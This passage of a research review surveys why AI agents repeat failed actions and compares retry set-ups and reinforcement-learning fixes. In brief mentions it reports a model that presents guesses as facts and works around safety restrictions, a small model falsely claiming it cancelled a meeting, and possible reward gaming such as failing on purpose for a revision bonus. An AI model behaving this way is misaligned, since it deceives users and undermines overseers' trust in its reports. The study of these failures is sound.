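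Across models, the share of games won was about one percentage point lower for each additional percentage point of games with loops. This is partly because of how the game works, since losing players use all 30 steps and so have more chances to revisit a page. Gemini 3 Pro looped in every hard game it lost. Loops in this game may be a sign that a model is lost rather than a separate cause of failure.

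One of Gemini's games started at "Luminogram", a kind of photographic image, and had to end at "Ionides", a family of art collectors. At step 9, the model chose the link to Athens from the Parthenon page, because the Athens page would probably lead to London and its museums. At step 15, it was back at the Parthenon and chose Athens again for almost the same reasons. At step 26, it wrote that it was stuck in a loop around Athens, chose Ephesus instead, and later won.

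The prompt lists the pages visited so far but not the model's earlier reasoning, so Gemini can't have copied its first argument for Athens. It got nearly the same question twice and gave the same answer, as the concentrated-answers explanation predicts. A weaker form of contamination is still possible, because "Athens" was in the list of visited pages and could have made Gemini more likely to choose that link.

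### Whether agents notice that they are repeating themselves

Ziomek and colleagues read the reasoning from 18 games by each of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. About two thirds of these games contained loops, and in nearly all of those the model wrote that it had been to the page before. It often then kept alternating between neighbouring pages until it ran out of steps. The sample is small, but it suggests that detecting a loop is not enough to escape it. Similarly, in tests with planted drafts, GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than usual after correctly identifying a draft as wrong.

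In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond once a loop is under way. They ran agents based on GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-72B and other models on simulated websites and used a program to find runs with repeated actions. They checked by hand that the website was working and the agent was at fault. They took snapshots of the context in these runs after the third identical action, and some after the sixth, and asked each tested model for the next step.

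In one snapshot, the agent was looking for an order dated April 19, 2023. It had tried three times to click the same link, which did not exist on the page. Its stated reason was first to go to page 2 of the order history, then to return to page 1, then to go to page 2 again, so comparing the reasoning alone would not have revealed the repetition.

OpenAI's o4-mini sorted the responses into three groups: the tested model repeated the action without noticing, changed the action without mentioning the repetition, or noticed the repetition and changed the action. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeated the action without noticing in 22.7% of cases, GPT-4o in 34.5% and Llama-3.1-70B in 59.1%.

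These figures have a wide margin of error because o4-mini agreed with human judges on only 76% of a sample from the whole benchmark. The instructions given to o4-mini also had no category for a model that notices it is repeating an action and repeats it anyway, as Gemini and Claude often did in the Wikipedia game.

Most models in the test were continuing another model's loop, so the test is closer to a planted history than to ordinary observation. Even a model that would never have clicked the missing link was given a history with three clicks on it. Zhang and colleagues did not run the same decision without the repeated clicks, so their test can't show whether a model copied the action or would have preferred it anyway.

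### Coding agents on real software projects

Failed edits produce the clearest loops in coding. Many coding agents change a file by quoting the old text and supplying its replacement, and the edit fails if the quotation is not exact. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) found a run in which an agent made 183 failed edits of this kind to one file, until it reached its spending limit. The paper's term for this pattern is "UnresolvedRetry".

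Agents seem to get stuck in a series of failed edits less often than they used to. *RepoLaunch* (2026) reports that this accounted for less than 4% of failures with the newer models it tested, compared with 23.4% with GPT-4 in the original SWE-agent study. The two studies used different tasks and categories, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Some of the improvement may also come from changes in editing tools since GPT-4.

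Edits that are applied successfully but don't solve the problem are harder to classify. In *When Requirements Interact* (2026), an agent running the model MiMo-V2.5 responded to 77% of failed tests by editing and testing again. Those new edits could have used a different approach or the same one.

The length of a run is an unreliable sign of looping. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. Hard tasks take more steps and produce more failures, and the same selection effect complicates Yang's fit to SWE-bench scores.

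What an agent does during a run is more informative than how many steps it takes. Using the same harness on a task that needed a one-line fix, a GPT-4 agent took 36 steps and a Claude 4 Sonnet agent took 37. The GPT-4 agent found the right file, then made a long series of edits that produced 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests. The Claude agent read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked it several times. On another task, a Kimi K2 agent also made a series of failed edits but eventually recovered and passed the test. It had read the code before its first edit, whereas a GPT-4 agent on the same task started editing at once and never recovered.

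Across all 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks, with a correlation of 0.68. Stronger models may read more before they edit, so the delay itself may not prevent loops.

The same data give some support to the idea that failures come more from the model than from the history of a particular run. Two agents that used Claude Opus 4.5 with different harnesses had the same result on 93% of tasks. Each solved just under 80%, so unrelated results would have matched on about 67%. Neither agent had the other's failed attempts in its context. But some of the agreement comes from tasks that are easy or hard for every model, and two failures on the same task may involve different mistakes.

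The 19 agents all failed the same twelve tasks, although these needed only small changes and people had rated them as fairly easy. In ten of them, the best agent tried to fix the bug in the wrong part of the program. For example, a bug in a plotting library doubled a figure's resolution every time a user saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The correct fix was three lines in the code that saves figures, but the agent edited four files that control the display. Its fixes in these tasks passed the tests it had written, so it had no reason to think the approach was wrong and retry.

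### Loops that come from the software around the model

An agent can also repeat itself because its harness keeps calling the model. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops with no effective limit. Their program reported 74, and they confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects. In 17 cases the software could retry a failed step forever. Another 16 had no limit on repeated tool calls, and 14 let several agents talk to each other indefinitely.

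In one project, the software requests a plan from a model and tries to convert the reply into a usable form. If the conversion fails, the software discards the error and calls the model again. The model receives no feedback about the failure, so it could return the same malformed plan every time and appear to be disregarding feedback. In another project, the software responds to an empty reply by adding "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and trying again. The context grows with every failure, and nothing stops the process if the replies stay empty.

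The 47 projects are less than 1% of those searched. The scan found places where a loop could run without limit, not observed cases of one doing so, so it doesn't measure how often such failures happen. It also leaves out models that make no progress within a properly limited loop. A limit on retries would stop the cost from growing but wouldn't change the model's next attempt.

Faults in a harness can also cause repetition by deleting part of the model's context. According to the blog post *Claude Code* by 404-logica-nao-encontrada, Anthropic published a report on April 23, 2026 that traced a decline in its coding assistant to three main causes. One was a fault that kept removing the model's earlier reasoning from the context, and users saw the assistant forget things and repeat itself. A model that no longer has its reasons for rejecting an approach may well try it again.

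### Complaints in conversation logs and developers' reports

It is hard to count how often users have to report the same mistake twice from logs of real conversations. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains coding sessions from 707 software projects. In one session, an agent kept changing the wrong setting of an animation although the user had corrected it several times. The study gave the session a success score of 10 out of 100. It sorts users' objections into corrections, rejections of the agent's work and reports that something is broken, but these categories don't show whether the agent had already made the same mistake.

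In ordinary chat logs, a repeated request is an ambiguous sign of dissatisfaction. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a user who asks for phone wallpaper ideas, then sends the same request with the word "Best" added. The user was probably dissatisfied but didn't say what was wrong with the first reply. Another user asks for 20 more summer-camp themes, then for 20 more again, and may just have wanted a longer list.

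How researchers collect chat logs also affects which complaints the logs contain. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes two widely used collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat's conversations come from people who received free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats, while LMSYS-Chat-1M's come from a site where people compare models. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) points out that WildChat users whose requests visibly fail may take the task elsewhere. The logs would not show a repeated complaint from someone who gave up after one repeated mistake.

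Coding logs have a similar bias. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, all from developers who had put their chat histories on GitHub or agreed to share them. These developers may be more experienced than most users at steering an agent away from a failed approach.

*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, says that the company identified six recurring kinds of failure in 886 internal sessions. The commentary describes a model that skips easy checks, presents guesses as facts and works around safety restrictions. Skipped checks could contribute to repeated mistakes, because an agent that doesn't test its work won't find out that its method has failed. But skipping a check is a different fault from trying the same method again after a test has failed.

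### Stronger models and harder tasks

On a fixed set of tasks, stronger models generally loop less. This is clear in the simulated environments and plausible for failed edits in coding. The difference is much smaller when the tasks are hard enough. When Ziomek and colleagues tested models on the hard Wikipedia games, nearly all of them, including the strongest, looped in more than 80% of games.

Agents that operate computers and phones loop far more on some tasks than on others. *TIDE* applied its loop ratio to existing logs of these agents, treating two almost identical screenshots as the same state. Loops made up 1.4% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's actions on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, but 21.6% on a set of Windows tasks, where its progress score was zero. For Qwen3-VL, a model with 235 billion parameters, loops made up 32.6% of actions on Android phones.

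For most of these agents, about half of the looping actions on OSWorld were clicks. The paper suggests that the agents had trouble locating buttons on the screen. An agent that has the right plan but misses the button will see an unchanged screen and may click the same spot again. A wider range of plans or a clean context would not necessarily help it click more accurately.

There is less evidence that stronger models are better at escaping a loop. Kimi K2 recovered more often than Llama 3.3 70B on medium games, but the two models may have looped in positions of different difficulty. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every model the same snapshots, and found no steady improvement among stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet unknowingly repeated the action more often than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet (32.5% against 22.7%), and increasing the size of Qwen2.5 from 7 to 72 billion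 parameters lowered the rate only from 35.1% to 31.2%.

The newest models with reported loop rates in these comparisons are Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from November 2025. Later models can probably handle many of the tasks on which these two looped, so a fair test of whether the newer models still get stuck would need tasks near the limit of their abilities.

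## Tests of different ways to set up a retry

Someone who builds an agent usually can't change the model's weights, but they can change what the model receives after a failure and how the software picks the model's next tokens. Each change tests one of the three explanations. Removing the failed attempt's words should help if the cause is context contamination, blocking the model's most likely answer should help if the cause is concentrated answers, and a clearer message should help if the cause is misunderstood feedback.

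### Five ways to continue after one failed call

Gumaan let one of his six small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, act freely in the simulated office. In one task it had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result in a file. It converted the distance correctly, then wrote

`write_file(path='reports/conversion.md', content=str(54.6806))`

The tool rejected this call, apparently because it expects a plain value and not a nested call such as `str(...)`. The harness could continue in five ways:

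- *Full record:* the call and its error message stay in the context, as in most agent software.
- *Added instruction:* the record stays, and the standing instructions at the start of the context tell the model not to repeat a call that has failed.
- *Description:* a short note replaces the call. It names the tool and the kind of error but doesn't quote the call.
- *Ban:* the record stays, but the software stops the model from writing the same string again.
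- *Deletion:* the call and the error message disappear, and the model continues from the successful conversion. This is a clean restart of a single step.

With the full record, the model wrote the same call five times in a row and ran out of steps.

Gumaan also measured how some of these changes affect the log-probability of a failed call, using the failures he constructed for all six models. The failed call was 13.2 nats less likely with the description than with the full record, which removed 76% of the record's harmful effect (the negative corrective gain). The call was still about 4 nats more likely than before the failure.

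In further tests on two of the models, a note that gave only the number of the failed attempt worked slightly better than the full description, so the benefit came from leaving out the call's words, as context contamination predicts, and not from the diagnosis. Clearer feedback had almost no effect. A longer error message that named the correct argument changed the log-probability of repetition by 0.2 nats, and the added instruction changed it by 0.07 nats. Both changes could be due to chance. Quoting the failed call in the error message raised the log-probability of repetition by 0.7 nats on average, with nearly all of the increase in the smaller model.

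### How the ban works

The software keeps a list of failed calls, each stored as a sequence of tokens. While the model writes its next action, the software repeats these steps for every token:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score.
2. The software compares the end of the text written so far with each banned sequence, leaving out that sequence's last token.
3. If they match, the next token could complete the banned call, so the software sets the score of that one token to minus infinity.
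4. The software picks the token with the highest remaining score.

It blocks the last token because a failed call and its correction usually begin the same way. Blocking the first token would rule out every call that starts with `write_file(`, including the correct one. Blocking only the last token lets the model write the shared beginning and then change any part of the rest. The list also includes each call with a leading space, since the space can change how the text splits into tokens.

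A drawback of this design is that the ban takes effect only after the model has written all but the end of the faulty call, and the software never goes back to an earlier token. In the file-saving task, the model again wrote `content=str(54.6806)`. It could not close the call there, so it added a comma and an extra argument called `error` containing part of the error message. It kept making calls like this until it ran out of steps. None repeated the original call verbatim, but all contained the original mistake.

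### Effects on repetition and on task success

The free runs used greedy decoding on 24 tasks of up to six steps each. The table also includes the description and the ban combined.

| Set-up | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 10 | 31% | 29% |
| Added instruction | 14 | 24% | 17% |
| Description | 8 | 16% | 8% |
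| Ban | 10 | 8% | 12% |
| Description and ban | 8 | 7% | 4% |
| Deletion | 8 | 80% | 67% |

The ban clearly reduced repetition, and deletion clearly increased it. With so few tasks, the smaller reductions from the description alone and from the instruction could be due to chance.

None of the changes that targeted the failed call's words led the agent to solve more tasks. With deletion and greedy decoding, the agent can never recover from a failed call, because the same context produces the same call again. The eight tasks it solved with deletion must therefore be those in which it made no failed call. Every set-up except the added instruction gives the model the same context until its first failure, so the agent solves these eight tasks in all of those set-ups. It recovered in two of the other 16 tasks with the full record or the ban, and in none with the description.

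This small model often had no better action to try. In 18% of its actions, it wrote prose where the harness expected a call, such as saying it had cancelled a meeting when it hadn't. Preventing a repeat saves a step, but a model that can't write the correct call will waste that step on a different mistake.

The added instruction is the exception, with four more tasks solved than with the full record. But it was in the context from the start, so it could have prevented first mistakes without improving any retry. Gumaan doesn't explain the gain.

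He also counted repeats after sorting each call's arguments into a standard order, and got the same percentages as for exact repeats. He concludes that the ban made the model write genuinely different calls. The file-saving task contradicts this, because a call there had an added `error` argument but the same mistake, which sorting the arguments doesn't reveal. The 8% is a fair count of verbatim repeats, but repeats of the same approach were probably more common.

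### Why clean restarts help in some tests and not in others

Deletion led to 2.6 times as many verbatim repeats. Yang, however, recommends clearing the context before every retry and calls this "always beneficial", and the coding user described by Nam and colleagues got a working fix by opening a new session. Three differences between the tests explain most of the conflict.

The main one is randomness. Greedy decoding from an unchanged context gives the same reply, so deleting the failed attempt could only reproduce it. An agent that makes one valid call and then the same failed call five times has a repeat rate of four in five, or 80%, so the measured figure is about as high as the six-step limit allows. Gumaan restricts the result to greedy decoding. Yang's formula instead assumes that every clean attempt is a new draw with the same chance of success, which does not hold under greedy decoding,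 where a second clean attempt at a failed step is certain to fail.

Deleting the failed calls that Gumaan constructed himself would prevent every verbatim repeat, because greedy decoding never produced those calls from a clean context. In the free runs, each failed call was the model's own first output. Deleting a failed attempt removes the contamination it causes but doesn't change the model's original tendency to produce it.

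If the software samples the model's output at random, deleting the record of the failed call and its error message reduces repetition when that record was making the model more likely to repeat the call, but increases repetition when the model would have used the error message to avoid the mistake.

The tests also measured different outcomes. Deletion greatly increased repetition, but the agent solved only two fewer tasks than with the full record, a difference that could be due to chance. The studies that favour clean contexts measured success, and their models sampled at random. Cheng and colleagues used temperatures of 0.6 or 1.0 for the open models, which did much better without a wrong draft in most tests. Their clean attempts didn't follow a failure by the same model, so the results show the harm from a draft more directly than the benefit of a restart. İşcan's test of small code models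 is closer to a real retry, because the models had already failed every problem. They solved about three times as many from a clean context as with their failed program in view. Restarting also helped most models solve more programming problems in Adnan and Kuhn's tests.

In İşcan's test, facts from running the failed program made up for the harm of keeping that program in the context. This points to the third difference between the tests, which is how useful the diagnosis was. A restart throws away the diagnosis along with the failed attempt, and losing a more useful diagnosis does more harm.

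### The cost of lost information

Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, used a guessing game to measure how much work it takes to recover from a mistake. An assistant running Llama 3.1 8B asks yes-or-no questions to find a hidden target, such as an animal, and rules out every candidate that doesn't fit an answer. If it misinterprets an answer and rules out the target, later questions can't bring the target back, and it eventually guesses wrong. The researchers then counted how many more questions, checks and wrong guesses it needed to find the target.

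An assistant that started again, remembering only that its last guess was wrong, needed 41.8 further interactions on average. One that asked the user to confirm each of its conclusions, from the latest to the earliest, needed 20.2. The researchers' own method, Loci, needed 8.1.

Loci estimates which conclusion is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the target is a king penguin, and the assistant has concluded that the animal can fly, is a bird and lives in the cold. The assistant guesses a snowy owl, and the user rejects it. Four candidates remain: king penguin, Adélie penguin, parrot and fruit bat. If each conclusion is right with probability 0.9, a candidate's weight is the product of 0.9 for every conclusion it fits and 0.1 for every one it contradicts. Both penguins contradict only "can fly" and the parrot contradicts only "lives in the cold", so each has a weight of 0.081. The bat contradicts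 both "is a bird" and "lives in the cold", so its weight is 0.009. The four weights add up to 0.252.

The score of a conclusion is the share of the total weight that belongs to candidates it rules out:

c_i = Σ b(x) × [1 − ℓ_i(x)]

where b(x) is candidate x's share of the weight, and ℓ_i(x) is 1 if conclusion i allows x and 0 if it rules x out. "Can fly" scores 0.162 / 0.252, or 0.64. "Lives in the cold" scores 0.36 and "is a bird" 0.04. Loci drops a conclusion with a high score, asks the user to confirm one with a middling score, and otherwise lets the assistant carry on.

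Starting again was less of a setback in conversations about hotels and similar services, where it took 3.2 further interactions, compared with 2.6 for Loci and 3.3 to 3.5 for simpler ways of locating the error. The assistant could recover a lost detail, such as the price range, by asking one direct question. Restarting takes more interactions when the lost information was slow to collect.

Llama was also worse than Loci at finding Llama's errors. Recovery took 41% fewer interactions on average when Loci ranked Llama's conclusions by how suspicious they were than when Llama ranked them itself. However, Loci needs a complete list of possible targets, which a failed proof or program doesn't have. The method also corrects a list of conclusions, so the experiment tests recovery from misunderstandings, not whether a model copies its failed replies.

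### Removing the model's replies and keeping the user's

Removing only the model's replies is less drastic than a restart. The user's messages, including any corrections, stay in the context.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested removing or replacing parts of the history in real conversations with four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2. GPT-5 judged each new reply against one written from the full history. Replacing the model's earlier replies with a placeholder lowered quality modestly. Replacing each with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping the full text. Deleting the whole conversation, including the user's messages, lowered quality substantially.

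Most of these conversations contained no reported failure, so the comparison is better evidence about ordinary chat than about retries. More than a third of the users' later messages made sense without any history. But the researchers also looked for *context pollution*, their term for earlier replies distorting later ones, and a judging model found it in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. In one conversation, a user received code for plotting data with UMAP, then asked for code that used another method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting that was wrong for t-SNE when the old code was in its context, but wrote correct code when it wasn't.

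To rule out length as the cause, Huang and colleagues regenerated the 96 replies that had the three most common kinds of pollution, this time replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of equal length. The judge found no pollution in any of the new replies. This result is less impressive than it looks, because a model can't carry over an error from a reply that has been removed.

Li and colleagues took 2,973 conversations, on tasks with objective scores, in which a user had revealed a request piece by piece. They replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the same model write its final answer again. The average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041). In a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 when they repeated the word to match the original length, so a shorter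 context doesn't explain the improvement.

The average change was small, but there were large effects in both directions. Scores rose by 0.223 for writing function calls and fell by 0.133 for programming, where an earlier draft may contain useful work. DeepSeek V3.2's average fell by 0.149. On tasks that a model either passes or fails, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into passes but also turned 195 of 1,329 passes into failures.

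A harness that can detect a failed answer could remove the replies only after a failure, which would avoid spoiling successful answers. The 51% rescue rate probably overstates how well this would work, though, because Li and colleagues compared each new answer with the original run, not with a second run of the unedited conversation. Outcomes varied somewhat between runs even at a temperature of zero, so some failures might have become successes without the edit.

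They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse than when it received the full request at once. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations. This is a generous measure, because they had about six chances per conversation to find a helpful replacement. Of the individual replacements, 32% improved the result, 58% made no difference and 11% made it worse.

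The researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, and 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. A reply's position poorly predicted whether replacing it would help, so a rule such as deleting the latest reply would often miss the harmful one. The method finds harmful replies only by trying each replacement and scoring the result, which an assistant can't do during a conversation.

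### Cleaning up a failed draft

A model could also edit a failed attempt before using it. Cheng and colleagues tested two versions of this, which they call context denoising. In one, the model rewrites the draft to improve it. In the other, it first plans a strategy for the problem without seeing the draft, then keeps only the steps of the draft that look correct and useful. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in five of the 18 comparisons.

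| Task and model | No draft | Wrong draft unchanged | Draft rewritten | Draft filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions: GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| Science questions: Nemotron-32B | 66.8 | 39.4 | 48.2 | 68.5 |
| Competition mathematics: GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 42.3 | 62.2 | 45.8 |
| Competition mathematics: Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 92.0 |
| Reasoning about code: Qwen3-32B | 75.8 | 54.0 | 65.4 | 62.9 |

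Filtering was the more reliable method overall. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a wrong draft still influences the model while it rewrites the draft, whereas the filter starts from a plan that the draft hasn't affected. Even so, a filtered draft beat having no draft in only 5 of the 18 comparisons. Both methods at least double the computation, which is enough for a second attempt from scratch. That second attempt will often be the better choice, unless the draft contains work that would take a lot of computation to redo.

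Rearranging the context takes less compute but is less reliable. When Cheng and colleagues moved the question to the beginning and the wrong draft to the middle, Nemotron-32B's score in competition mathematics rose from 65.5% to 73.8%, but GPT-OSS-120B's score on reasoning about code fell from 81.0% to 55.5%.

Another suggestion, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, is to repeat the question at the end, so that the model's latest input is the task and not a challenge to its answer. They had found that models waver on simple facts when asked to review their answers. The remedy is therefore mainly for models that abandon correct answers, not for those that repeat wrong ones. It also has limits, since He and colleagues found that models still lost accuracy when "You are wrong" came with a new wording of the problem.

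### A puzzle that a model solved more often with false observations

If an unchanged context leads a model to repeat an action, even misleading new information might break the loop. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found some evidence of this with a mechanical puzzle called a lockbox. It has four moving parts, each with two positions, and the model has to discover how some parts block others. The model chooses one part at a time and has 20 steps to move the part that opens the box.

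With a real robot arm, OpenAI's o1 solved the puzzle in 8 of 10 trials whether it received colour photographs, photographs with depth or an exact description of every part's position. It took 11 steps to reach that success rate with colour photographs and 15 with the exact description, even though it misread the photographs much more often. Ten trials are too few to draw a firm conclusion from this difference.

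The researchers therefore ran a simulation in which GPT-4o received exact descriptions, except that the software sometimes reported the opposite of what an action had done. With accurate reports, the model solved 7 of 30 trials (23%). When 40% of the reports were false, it solved roughly 20, about 2.85 times as many. Loops, which they define as a series of at least three actions that occurs more than once in a trial, became about a quarter less common. Success fell again at higher rates of false reports.

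A false report makes the context differ from the one that led to the last failed action, so this result fits the idea that the model needs something new to act differently. But 40% was the best of seven settings, which probably exaggerates the benefit. Loops and failure also go together partly because an unsolved trial lasts longer, leaving more time for loops. Zenkri and Brock didn't compare false reports with a higher temperature, which would add variety without misleading the model. A simple trial-and-error strategy modelled on human behaviour solved the puzzle every time with exact information, so accurate observations don't by themselves prevent success.

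### What users and builders can do

A user whose assistant has returned the same failed fix twice has good reason to open a new session. There is evidence from many models and tasks that a failed attempt in the context lowers the chance of success, although the effect is small for some of the strongest models. It also makes sense to describe what the failure revealed in a sentence or two and leave out the failed code. For the spreadsheet program that crashed on "1,299", the description could be "The prices contain commas, and removing spaces didn't help." This second suggestion is less certain, because its support comes from Gumaan's descriptions, which reduced repetition in very small models without raising success, and from Huang and colleagues' one-sentence summaries, which worked well in ordinary conversations.

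Agent builders should check whether the software uses greedy decoding before adding automatic restarts. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so a restart from exactly the same context repeats the same failure. This reasoning doesn't depend on Gumaan's small sample. The retry needs random sampling, a note about the failure or some other change to the context. If the model has spent many steps collecting information, the harness should keep the results of the successful steps and remove only the failed ones.

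A builder who controls the decoding can easily ban exact repeats, which reliably stops the simplest loops. The ban should not be the only measure, because the model can make the same mistake in a slightly different string. Replacing a failed call with a description is also easy, but it may hide a detail the model needs, such as the exact value that the tool rejected. Gumaan tested both methods on complete tasks with only one model, which had half a billion parameters, so builders who use a larger model should compare the methods on their own tasks, counting solved tasks as well as repeated calls.

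Removing all of a model's earlier replies helped with function calls but hurt programming, and it could help one model and hurt another, so the evidence doesn't support doing it as a general rule. Removing them only after a test has failed is safer, because it can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

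## Training experiments that reward a changed approach

Changing the context or the decoding leaves a model's weights unchanged. Developers can also train a model to respond differently after a failure. Most experiments of this kind use reinforcement learning, and they differ mainly in which behaviour they reward.

### Why a reward for one correct answer doesn't teach revision

In ordinary RLVR, the model answers each question *x* once, so the reward depends only on answers drawn from π_θ(· | x). A retry is drawn from a different distribution, π_θ(· | x, c), where *c* includes the failed attempt. Training changes this second distribution only because the two share weights, and the change can be harmful. After single-turn training, some models gave fewer distinct answers when they retried.

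Plain RLVR also does little to protect a model from errors in its context. Nam and colleagues trained three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, then tested them with wrong answers planted in the conversation. Averaged over the models and six test sets, accuracy after three planted mistakes by the assistant was 37% before training and 41% afterwards. With a wrong suggestion from the user, it was 33% both before and after. Qwen2.5-3B's score on school science questions with a wrong suggestion fell from 72% to 14% after training.

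Cheng and colleagues found a similar result when they trained GPT-OSS-20B with GRPO, a common version of RLVR that compares each reward with the average for the same question. A wrong draft had lowered the model's scores on four sets of competition problems by 27 to 38 points. Rewarding only the final answer during training recovered just 2 to 5 of those points.

### A bonus for improving on the first attempt

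SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early method for rewarding revision directly. The model answers a question, receives an instruction to revise, and answers again. Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *ReAPO*, describe its two stages. The first stage trains the second attempt while keeping first attempts close to those of the original model. The second stage trains both attempts together and adds a bonus for progress:

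reward for the second attempt = r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. In mathematics, α was 10. Correcting a wrong answer therefore earns 11, keeping a right one earns 1, and replacing a right answer with a wrong one costs 10. Without such measures, a model could raise its score by giving its best answer first and repeating it.

A second wrong answer does not receive the bonus, whether it repeats the first word for word or uses a completely new method. The bonus therefore rewards a changed approach only when it leads to a correct answer.

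A large bonus could also encourage the model to fail on purpose if training gave the first attempt credit for the bonus earned on the second. A wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total reward of 11, while two right answers earn 2.

In SCoRe, the model is prompted for a second answer without being told whether the first was correct, so it has to learn when to revise as well as how. This is harder than responding to a failed test, and a model that learns to do it won't necessarily repeat fewer mistakes once someone reports them.

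### Penalising repeated answers

Liu and colleagues train models on conversations in which a wrong answer brings only a message such as "Try again" and a correct answer ends the conversation. They call the method Unary Feedback as Observation (UFO), where "unary" means that there is only one kind of message. The method can turn any collection of questions with known answers into practice at retrying.

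The reward for a conversation is

γ^t − λ(1 − E/T)

where *t* is the turn with the correct answer, *T* is the number of turns and *E* is the number of distinct answers. If the model never succeeds, the first term is zero. Because γ is below one, early success earns more than late success. The second term is a penalty for repetition, and λ sets its strength.

The table shows five possible conversations in which the correct answer is 18 and the limit is five turns. The value of γ is 0.5, as in the experiment, and the value of λ is 0.1, chosen for illustration.

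| Answers | E/T | Reward for success | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1/1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 12, 18 | 2/2 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 12, 12, 15, 12, 18 | 3/5 | 0.031 | 0.040 | −0.009 |
| 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 | 5/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 1/5 | 0 | 0.080 | −0.080 |

The model finds the answer in the third conversation but not in the fourth, yet the third scores slightly lower because success on the fifth turn is worth so little. With λ below about 0.08, the third would score higher. The fourth conversation also shows how a model could avoid the penalty without improving its reasoning, by making the same mistake each time and changing only the final number.

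Liu and colleagues trained five Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and report that their method raised the success rate within five turns by up to 14% compared with single-turn training. On problems like those used in training, the gain was 5.5 to 10.9 percentage points. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, reached 88.5% instead of 79.7%. The benefit often carried over to other subjects, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 44.5% to 39.8% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages.

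Differently trained versions of the model did about equally well when they had only one attempt, and the gap widened as the number of attempts grew. This suggests that much of the benefit came from better retries. Further comparisons varied parts of the method:

- Training with up to ten turns was no better than training with up to five.
- Peak performance was more than 8% higher with a feedback message than with a blank one, and the wording of the message made little difference.
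- Halving the reward with each turn led to about 10% fewer attempts than a constant reward, with a similar success rate.

None of these comparisons removes the repetition penalty, so they can't show how much it contributed. Multi-turn training discourages repetition even without a penalty, because a model that repeats a wrong answer wastes one of its chances to earn the reward for success.

The share of distinct answers rose from 80% to over 90% during training. Part of this rise could come from solving more problems on the first turn, because a conversation that ends after one correct answer has an E/T of 1. For example, a model that solves half of its problems on the first turn and averages an E/T of 0.6 on the rest has an overall average of 0.8. If it later solves three quarters on the first turn and retries exactly as before, the overall average rises to 0.9. Measuring only conversations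 that began with a wrong answer would separate this effect from any change in how the model retries.

It is also unclear whether the models learned new methods or only learned to give different answers. Some of the largest gains came on MMLU, where a model can succeed within five turns just by not repeating an option. Qwen2.5-3B's success rate on that test was 85.2% after training with unary feedback, compared with 66.8% after single-turn training. The gains on open mathematics problems are better evidence of improved reasoning, because those problems have too many possible answers to try one by one.

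A model told only to "try again" must also find its own error. According to Nam and colleagues, Klissarov and colleagues (2026) instead train a model through conversations between a teacher model and a student model that have different information. This training could help a model use a diagnosis of its error, which a penalty for repeated answers does not address.

### Separate credit for each attempt

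If a model fails and then succeeds, rewarding the whole conversation makes the failed attempt more likely as well as the successful one. Dao and colleagues propose Retry-Aware Policy Optimization (ReAPO), which scores the attempts separately.

For each question, the model writes 16 independent first answers. After each wrong one, it receives a message saying that the answer is wrong and asking it to try something else. Most of the experiments allow one retry. Training then pools all the attempts at the question and gives each a score, called an advantage:

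advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose a model gives only three first answers, which are wrong, right and wrong, then retries the two wrong ones and gets only the first retry right. The five rewards are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.22, and each wrong one gets −0.82. The successful retry therefore becomes more likely, but the failure before it does not. A wrong retry gets −0.82 whether it repeats the first answer or gives a new one, so ReAPO has no special penalty for repetition.

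The method comes from a simple goal, which is to minimise the expected number of failures before the first success. Let q_m be the chance that attempt *m* succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. A small increase in q_m reduces the expected number of failures by approximately

α_m × c_m × (increase in q_m)

where α_m is the chance that the model needs attempt *m* at all, and c_m is the expected number of further attempts if attempt *m* fails.

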